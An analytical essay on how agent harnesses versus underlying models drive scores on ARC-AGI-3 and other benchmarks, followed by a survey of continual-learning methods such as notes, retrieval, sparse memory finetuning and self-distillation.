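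ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded. It consists of 135 handmade games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, gets no instructions, and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its competition. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers deliberately made the public games easier and left out some of the mechanics found in the hidden ones. Scores on the public and semi-private sets are therefore not comparable.

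The scoring rule rewards economy as well as success. *Schema* (2026), a paper on one of the harnesses built for these games, gives the formula. If a game has L levels and the agent completes the first k, its score is the smaller of A and B:

A = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

B = Σ l × min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L), summed over levels l = 1 to k

Here a_l is the number of actions the agent took on level l, and h_l is the human baseline. The baseline is the median for people who finished the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Suppose an agent completes the first three levels of a six-level game. At human pace it scores 6/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, each level earns a quarter of the credit and the score falls to 7%. An agent can therefore score low because it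 completed few or no levels, or because it took many more actions than people did.

In spring 2026 the best models scored under 1% on the semi-private games, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to find out why. The models often worked out what a control did but not how it helped reach the goal, or mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Breakout. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions based on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

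These look like failures of reasoning, which a more intelligent model would avoid. Some of them may have come from the harness.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI credits with solving open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so on the next turn the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

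OpenAI changed both behaviours with two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in its context from one action to the next. Compaction replaces an overlong history with a summary, so the model keeps the gist of its early discoveries. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

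The weights were the same in both runs, so the model was capable of more than it achieved with the official harness. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so the contribution of each is unknown. The correct baseline is 13.3%, because the better-known 7.8% comes from the harder games.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of about 30%. Chollet nevertheless accepted much of the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them, even though companies may then compete under different conditions.

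### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

In September ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model should reason.

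| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Standard run cost $26,098 and the best Provider Adapter run cost $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also corrects a comparison that spread widely at launch, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

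The table gives some evidence that a richer harness and extra reasoning can substitute for each other. The richer harness, the Provider Adapter, added 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, a model has to work out much of the game again on every turn, and extra reasoning helps it do so. In the Provider Adapter, it can build on its earlier work, so extra reasoning adds little. The games may also be too easy in that harness to show any further benefit.

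The bottom row is odd because a model with reasoning switched off presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve. The rise in its score from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came mostly from access to a fuller history of the game, but this is a guess because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Astra was already good at this. It invented a compact notation for its notes and recorded one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Some of its advantage over older models in the Standard harness may therefore come from better note-taking, since models in the same harness can still differ in how well they use memory.

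### Near-perfect scores from outside builders

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for the model on ARC-AGI-3 and notes that the short testing window allowed only high-effort runs. Outside developers claim much higher scores with the same model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the SDK completed every level, and that NVIDIA's harness reached 100% with Opus 5.

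Strands Agents' 99.95% covers 25 games, the size of the public set, while the verified 30.16% comes from the semi-private set. The difference therefore reflects easier games as well as a better harness. Opus 5 would probably have scored above 30% on the public games even in the Standard harness. Strands Agents also makes the software it was testing.

Its harness writes every board position to a log file and lets the model search the log, write programs and run them before it chooses a batch of moves. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The design comes from *PRO-LONG* (2026), a paper on what it calls programmatic memory. The harness in that paper logs every observation, action and outcome without filtering them by importance, and the model uses code to find what it needs. This kept searches manageable in logs of more than 100,000 lines.

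Besides having a better memory, a system like this can write a simulator of the game and search for a winning sequence before it makes a move. When ARC Prize ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, the model built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools.

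Memory and code tools did not guarantee a good result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists outside harnesses with their scores on the public games, nearly all self-reported and unverified. In May 2026, ARC Prize itself adapted the agent OpenClaw, giving it memory and the ability to run code, and it scored 5.2%. That month, a team of six agents with a shared workspace scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. By late July, the leaderboard had three entries with claimed scores of 99% or more, one of which cost $400 to run.

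Better models probably account for part of this rise, since rich harnesses scored lower with older models. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that rewrites its own instructions and memory. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it scored 20.5% on the leaderboard. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a forum post by lairv, reports that the company Symbolica claimed 36% on the benchmark's first day with its own harness. An agent that searched its game logs with code, much as PRO-LONG does, reached 50.2% in March. Richer harnesses therefore seem to have lifted the spring models well above 1%, but not to the near-perfect scores that builders reported with the July models. Builders were also improving their harnesses during those months.

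A harness can also pass on what another agent has learned. In an experiment by Agno, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% on its own. With notes from GPT-5.6, it scored 96.42% and used a third as many tokens. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) explains that the notes were manuals for the games. The second score therefore measures how well a model follows a manual, which is useful but different from working out an unfamiliar game.

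### A better harness against a better model

The closest comparison to a two-by-two uses GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. For both models, the richer harness uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's scores are from runs at maximum effort.

| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 98.6% semi-private |

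Percentage points are a poor measure of these gains, because a score has less room to rise as it nears 100%. Log-odds partly correct for this. The log-odds of a score p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

This reverses the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI and METR use. Rises from 50% to 73% and from 90% to 96% each count as one unit.

| Change | Games | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 25 | 1.4 |
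| Richer harness for GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 36 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | Semi-private | 55 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | Semi-private | 62 | 6.0 |

On these figures, replacing Sol with Astra had about twice the effect of giving Sol the richer harness. Between spring and September, better models raised the Standard score from 0.43% to 62.7%, a larger gain in log-odds than either harness change produced. This fits the scaling view well, since the gain required no added memory system. The richer harness also seems to have helped the stronger model more, which would make models and harnesses complements.

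That last inference is shaky because Sol's score with the richer harness comes from easier games. Sol's two Standard scores differ by 0.6 log-odds. If the same difference applied in the richer harness, Sol would have scored about 25% on the semi-private games, but nobody knows whether it would. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of official scores up to 20 November, still shows Sol at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%, and lists no richer-harness run of either model on the semi-private games.

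The 100% ceiling is an even bigger problem for the log-odds calculation. Astra's 99.9% at high effort is 2.7 log-odds above its 98.6% at maximum effort. That is nearly as large as the whole step from Sol to Astra, although the scores differ by only 1.3 points and the higher one came from less reasoning. A perfect score would give an infinite gain. The calculation also treats the benchmark's score as a success rate, but the score combines levels completed with actions saved.

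The data therefore can't show whether the harness or the model contributed more, or how strongly they reinforce each other, but they do show that both made a large difference on these games. Later scores don't resolve these questions either, because ARC Prize's table does not name the harness behind each score. By November, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 had also all passed 96%, which leaves little room for a better model or a better harness to raise the score.

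### Programming harnesses that made little difference

Several experiments found that a good harness did not greatly improve programming agents, in contrast to the ARC-AGI-3 results.

In February 2026 METR tested two of its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, against Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI develop for their models. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and the harness carries out the highest-rated action.

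METR compared the agents' time horizons and checked whether the differences were real using bootstrap samples, which are random redraws from the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither harness had a clear advantage. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, so Codex may have been slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

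Anthropic and OpenAI build Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check in on the work, but METR's agents worked alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, but raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimated time horizon.

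In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. With 50 tasks, an 8-point gap is only four tasks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing with both models, such as sitting idle until time ran out.

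Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the longest series of tests, reported in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming harness, using the same model each time. Each release attempted 50 real software bugs, twice per bug. If the engineers' work on the harness were improving the agent, later releases should have fixed more bugs.

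Later releases did not reliably fix more bugs. According to *Don't Blame the LLM*, a summary of the paper by a programmer, Vaughan, the share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5%. The correlation between release order and success was 0.208, which could easily be due to chance. Token use nearly doubled. Changes to the parts that manage context and communicate with the model were the most likely to accompany a drop in quality, and the project's automatic checks had missed every drop that the researchers traced.

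This is good evidence that more harness engineering doesn't automatically produce a better agent. It is weaker evidence that harnesses don't matter, for three reasons. The model was fairly small and may not have been able to use the newer features. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, which may have penalised releases that took more steps. And all 35 releases belonged to one product, whose basic loop already worked when the series began.

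A harness can even make a model perform worse. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models had to write one missing piece of a program. They did better when they were given the file than when they had to find and edit it in ten steps through an agent harness. One model trained for agent work needed 75 steps in the harness to match the result without one.

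### When the harness reverses the ranking

CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its team had tested every model in the same harness, CORE-Agent, to keep the comparison fair. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms his finding and gives enough figures to fill a two-by-two table.

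| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that the newer model was worse, and one who used only Opus 4.1 would conclude that Claude Code was the worse harness. Both would miss the large gain from using the newer model with Claude Code. Either change alone helped little or made results worse, so the newer model and newer harness were strong complements in this case.

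The team then found that its grading had rejected some correct answers. After it regraded eight tasks and removed an impossible one, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. Only the earlier rise from 42% to 78% reflects the change of harness. The benchmark has only about 40 tasks, but a 36-point gap is too large to be mostly luck.

The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Tuning can't fully explain the results, because the older Sonnet 4 also improved in Claude Code, from 33% to 47%. If the instructions did hinder stronger models, they resemble the context resets that Anthropic's engineers removed once a better model made them unnecessary.

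A larger experiment found that the effect of the harness varies a lot between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One of Starace's preregistered predictions was that more capable models would depend less on the harness, as expected if intelligence can substitute for good equipment.

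The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher in one harness than in another, the largest gap of any model, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. With those runs counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. The plain harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a harness that makes the model write a plan first may have restored some of that reasoning.

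### Under-elicitation

A test under-elicits a model when its conditions keep the model from using abilities it has. A low score alone therefore can't show whether the model lacks an ability or the test failed to elicit it. The harness for GPT-5.6 Sol was deleting most of what the model had worked out, which made it seem unable to learn from one move to the next. Starace cites earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems on a programming benchmark when testers made little effort to get the best from it, and 62% when they made more.

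The choice of harness affects measurements of progress as well as rankings of models. If evaluators find a good harness for new models but never retest the old ones with it, some of the apparent progress in models will be progress in harnesses. If they keep an old harness for consistency, they may miss progress, as nearly happened with CORE-Bench. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering on the harness for two of the models in its original time-horizon research and much less on the others. METR treats the resulting estimates as lower bounds.

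The opposite error is also possible. A builder who can replay the 25 public games freely may put some of his own understanding of them into the harness, even unintentionally. The agent's score then partly reflects the builder's intelligence. Hidden games protect against this, so a semi-private result for Opus 5 in one of the outside harnesses would be more informative than another perfect public score.

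### What makes a harness matter

The large effects came from restoring information that the model had been missing. In ARC-AGI-3, the plain harness discarded information that the model had produced and that OpenAI had trained it to use. In the task with the missing piece of code, the harness did not provide the file until the model searched for it. The programming studies mostly compared harnesses that already gave the model the information it needed. Qwen Code, for instance, includes the full conversation history in every call to the model. When both harnesses do this, a more sophisticated arrangement of planners and helpers can add much less.

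Code tools are a partial exception, because they let an agent do something new instead of just remembering more. An agent that can write a simulator of a game can test a hundred moves without making any in the real game. But both sides of the comparison in the programming studies had such tools, so those studies don't measure the tools' value.

Task length should matter too, because the harness or the model has to choose what to keep once a task no longer fits in the context window. ARC-AGI-3 games were long enough for this to happen, and deleting the oldest messages was a bad choice. In the Qwen Code study, 45 of the 50 bugs would take a person less than an hour to fix, so a harness's long-term memory could hardly improve the results.

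## Experiments on memory and learning after training

The strongest case for lasting memory comes from work that takes much longer than fixing a bug. In a June 2025 essay on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. They tidied transcripts, picked out clips and co-wrote essays, and he rated them five out of ten. He was more bothered that they never got better. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting. He concluded that this kind of learning, more than raw intelligence, makes people useful at work. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice.

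Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continual learning distracts researchers because it is an attractive puzzle. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he wrote that if developers keep scaling their systems, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". A reader commenting on Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, summarised his proposal as expanding context, memory and retrieval until a model seems to learn continuously.

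Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that something other than learning usually held agents back. In mid-2025, agents did worse at software engineering than a person given three hours, which he attributed to poor agency and confusion. He added that people often count how fast someone learns on the job as part of intelligence. The best agents have since gone well past three hours on METR's tasks, so the obstacles Greenblatt named have shrunk. If Patel is right, a lack of learning should now explain more of the remaining failures.

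A model in use can learn through its context window, through notes that a harness stores, or through changes to its weights.

### Learning in the context window

Patel saw a model learn within its context window when he co-wrote essays with it. The first few paragraphs it suggested were bad, but its suggestions improved after he rewrote them. The model lost this improvement when the session ended. Lessons could also disappear before then, when the harness summarised the history. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that Patel had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

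*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures how much a larger context window helps an agent that can also keep files. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, so files and summaries didn't fully make up for a smaller window. But the gap should have grown if the agent with the smaller window had been losing more and more of what it learned. The larger window may have helped mostly by letting the model consider more material at once.

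### Notes and retrieval

A harness can save a model's lessons from one task as notes and put some or all of them into the context window before the next task. A common way to select from them is to convert each note and the new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieve the note whose numbers are closest to the request's.

Giving a model notes can clearly improve its performance. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 32-billion-weight model attempted chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but its success rate on ten-step chains was close to zero even with the playbook.

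A harder test is whether notes still help when the work changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash tasks in blocks of 50 and didn't tell it when one kind of task gave way to another. They compared three methods:

- ReasoningBank saves a note after each task and retrieves the one most similar to the new request.
- GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt that the agent sees on every task.
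- Meta-Harness has a programming agent edit the prompt, the notes and the harness's own code.

After each block, the researchers tested the agent on fresh tasks of every kind. The table gives its average gain over the original harness, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain just after practising a kind of task | Gain at the end, across all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 3.7 |
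| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In one sequence, users first left out information that the agent needed, so it had to ask. In the next block they supplied everything, and the agent lost points for unnecessary questions. With GEPA, the first block raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second block, because GEPA had rewritten the instructions to tell the agent to act without asking. With ReasoningBank, the gain fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. The two kinds of request were worded almost identically, so for 52% of the incomplete ones the agent now retrieved a note from the second block.

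An agent can therefore forget even when its weights don't change. However, it could have covered both blocks with one sentence telling it to ask if something is missing and otherwise go ahead. Its failure to write that sentence looks like poor reasoning as much as poor memory, and a stronger model might do better. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show whether it would. They also didn't tell the agent to preserve its earlier skills, which might have helped.

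GEPA sometimes avoided the problem by itself. When the tasks changed from science experiments to software tools to databases, it added new sections to the prompt and kept the old ones word for word. In another sequence, it condensed seven sections on databases into one, and a 4-point gain disappeared.

### Changing the weights

Developers can teach a finished model something new by finetuning it, which means training its weights further on new examples. This can damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the training error is measured only on the new examples. Developers can mix in old examples to limit the damage, but the amount of old material they need to include grows as the model learns more.

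Sparse memory finetuning limits the damage by changing very few weights at a time. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a small language model with a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only a tiny fraction of the table. To learn a new fact, the training procedure counts how often the fact's text uses each slot, then gives slot i a score:

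score(i) = (uses of slot i / uses of all slots) × ln((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. If every batch uses a slot, the slot probably serves a general purpose. Its logarithm is zero, so the procedure leaves it unchanged. The procedure changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment.

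In that experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and was then retested on a different set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary finetuning and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of extra weights. With sparse memory finetuning it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

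Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in an independent test, reported in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory tables to an existing model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions.

| Method | Change in medical score (points) | Change in general trivia score (points) |
|---|---|---|
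| Sparse memory finetuning | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| LoRA | +4.6 | −6.3 |
| Ordinary finetuning | +5.4 | −9.3 |

Here the model forgot less but also learned less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports a task-dependent trade-off between learning and retention. All three experiments tested knowledge with short questions. Since a file of notes can store facts well, skills are the more important test of whether weights need to change.

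*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tests a method for teaching a model new skills. One copy of the model gets a worked example in its context window and another copy doesn't. Training then pushes the second copy's answers towards the first's, so that the second copy eventually behaves as if it had seen the example. This moves what a model learns in its context into its weights. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that developers lacked a way to do this. With this method, the model learned three skills in sequence and kept the earlier ones, while ordinary finetuning quickly damaged them.

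Reinforcement learning can also add skills in sequence. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, then science, then tool use, then programming. Its average score on ten tests rose at every stage, from 61.6 to 69.9 overall. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 32.7 to 44.7 during the mathematics stage, then to 57.3 by the end of the stages on other subjects. The later training seems to have improved its general reasoning, as the scaling view predicts.

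*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and found that none worked best on every task. A version of self-distillation did best on three unrelated skills, and was the only method to finish at or above the model's original level on all three. But it did badly when facts in Wikipedia changed, and its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning handled those changes better, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports. The right answer there depends heavily on luck, so the reward is noisy and can train a model to repeat mistakes that happened to be rewarded.

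### New architectures and tired networks

Google Research has proposed networks that keep learning while they run. Its Titans design attaches a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay fixed. The small network adjusts its weights whenever the input is unexpected. A later design, Nested Learning, has some layers that change immediately and others that change slowly to preserve older knowledge.

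HOPE, a model that uses Nested Learning, beat standard language models on several benchmarks. It has at most 1.3 billion weights. The roboticist Chris Paxton told the publication Transformer that it was far from being usable on "anything more than toy tasks". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made models forget a little less. Google's tests didn't show whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

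The comparison of eight methods included a related technique, In-place TTT, which adjusts some of a model's weights for each input. On the share price task, it was right 46.9% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. This version reset the weights after every input, so the result isn't evidence against designs that keep their changes.

Sutton and his colleagues have studied a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things as it trains for a long time. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a much simpler network.

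Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how useful each unit in the network is. It occasionally resets a few of the least useful units to new random weights, which gives the network fresh units to learn with. This kept the network learning over thousands of tasks. It doesn't protect old knowledge, so it doesn't by itself prevent catastrophic forgetting. The experiments also used small networks, and nobody has shown that the method would let a large language model learn for years.

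### The environment-learning law

EdgeBench has the most extensive data on how current agents improve during a single long task. Its 134 tasks include building scientific models, rewriting large programs, solving optimisation problems, preparing professional documents, proving theorems and playing games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The agent can test its work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments.

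In one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them noticeably improved its best score. When the judge's feedback showed that the agent's model of the two colliding objects was the main weakness, the agent concentrated on that and raised that part of its score from 64 to 89 in about an hour.

The researchers ran five models three times on each task for 12 hours. They extended some runs to 28 hours, and ran two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks. Progress on a single task was jerky, but the average over many tasks closely followed a curve that they call a log-sigmoid:

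S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

- S(t) is the average best score after t hours.
- S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of S_max.
- β sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose that S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 1. The score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight. After the first hour, each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

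The researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of linked parts, where solving one part helps with its neighbours. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, progress is proportional to x(1 − x). It is slow at first, when few parts are available to build on, and slow at the end, when few are left to solve. They measure time logarithmically because harder parts take many times more searching. This gives

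dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

and the solution is the formula above, with x = S / S_max.

The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average over 12 hours, and when fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest to within about a point. This makes the curve useful for forecasting, but the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with a typical error of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one, and a straight line in logarithmic time was off by only 0.72. A best-so-far score can never fall, so its average over 134 tasks is bound to be fairly smooth.

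A rising curve could also be due to luck, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a better result even if the agent learned nothing. The researchers checked this on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent builds on its earlier work.

### A new capacity or more general capability

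*EdgeBench* reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months since September 2025. The researchers measured how many points each new model gained in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because the models' first attempts scored about the same. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is one doubling every 74 days, somewhat faster than the three-month estimate, which the researchers got by fitting a line to the leading models.

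The exact rate is uncertain because it comes from only 18 tasks, and when the earliest gain is small, a point or two of error changes the ratio a lot. Scores can't exceed 100, so the gain can't keep doubling for long on the same tasks. Still, newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they weren't simply trying more often.

These agents learned from their context windows and files during a run, as earlier agents could, without changing their weights. The simplest explanation is that general capability makes a model better at interpreting feedback and choosing what to try next. Scores on all 134 tasks fit this fairly well.

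| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

The models finished in the same order as after two hours. GLM-5.1 is a partial exception, because it gained almost as much as GPT-5.5 after starting about 11 points lower. It may have had more easy points left to gain, or it may be unusually good at long runs for a model of its general capability.

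Developers also trained models to work on long tasks during this period. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was trained to compress its own history. Some of the increase in learning speed could therefore come from training in agency. A better test would compare the learning speeds of models that score the same on short benchmarks. If the speeds differed a lot, general capability couldn't be the whole explanation.

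Lasting memory isn't the cause, because each run starts from scratch and the agent loses what it learned about gravitational waves between runs. The longest runs lasted three days, too short to address Patel's complaint about what an employee knows after six months.

### Context scaling

Lambert's proposal needs a way to tell whether better context is worth paying for. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, offers one. He describes a model as P_θ(d | c), the probability that it makes decision d when it has weights θ and sees context c. Developers can spend money on training the weights, on more reasoning for each decision, or on the systems that put information into c. To credit an improvement to one of these, an experimenter has to hold the other two fixed. The value of a context c is then

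V(c; b) = E[U | c] − E[U | b]

where U is how well the task goes, E is the average over many attempts, and b is a baseline context. This is the removal test applied to information.

Qiu lists four ways for context to fail, and each has appeared in an experiment or example in this debate:

- The information never reaches the model. The plain harness for ARC-AGI-3 discarded the model's earlier reasoning.
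- It arrives distorted. Claude Code's summary left out why Patel had made a change.
- The system selects the wrong information. ReasoningBank retrieved notes about a different kind of request.
- The model has the right information but doesn't use it well. Haznitrama and colleagues' models lost track of a box game even with a full record of their moves.

Stronger models should help most with the last of these. Qiu also expects them to make clever ways of arranging and summarising context less valuable. Systems that collect and store current information should keep their value for tasks that depend on it. He accepts that there would be little reason to treat context as a separate kind of progress if putting more resources into it stopped producing gains with the model and its reasoning held fixed.

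Qiu reports no experiments of his own, and the studies he cites support different conclusions. In one, a smaller model with a large store of documents beat a bigger model that used the same training compute, so information partly substituted for size. Another fitted performance on three tasks with a formula that multiplies a term for training compute by a term for context length, so in that formula more of either increases the benefit of the other.

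### Whether notes are enough

Two posts on AI discussion forums reach opposite conclusions about what happens next. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, because a day's work provides very little data to train on and using it risks catastrophic forgetting. The post argues that it is easier to train models to write and use good notes, and leave real gains in intelligence to the next generation of models. It describes the training method as an untested sketch.

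*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that models already have enormous knowledge in their weights and can hold hundreds of pages in context, but have no way to move what they learn in context into their weights. The post argues that continual learning could arrive sooner than most people assume if recent methods for doing this work at scale. Self-distillation is one such method, but the published tests are small. The experiments on weights described above used models with half a billion to 8 billion weights, and it isn't clear how forgetting changes with size. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and broad pretraining reduce interference between old and new knowledge, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

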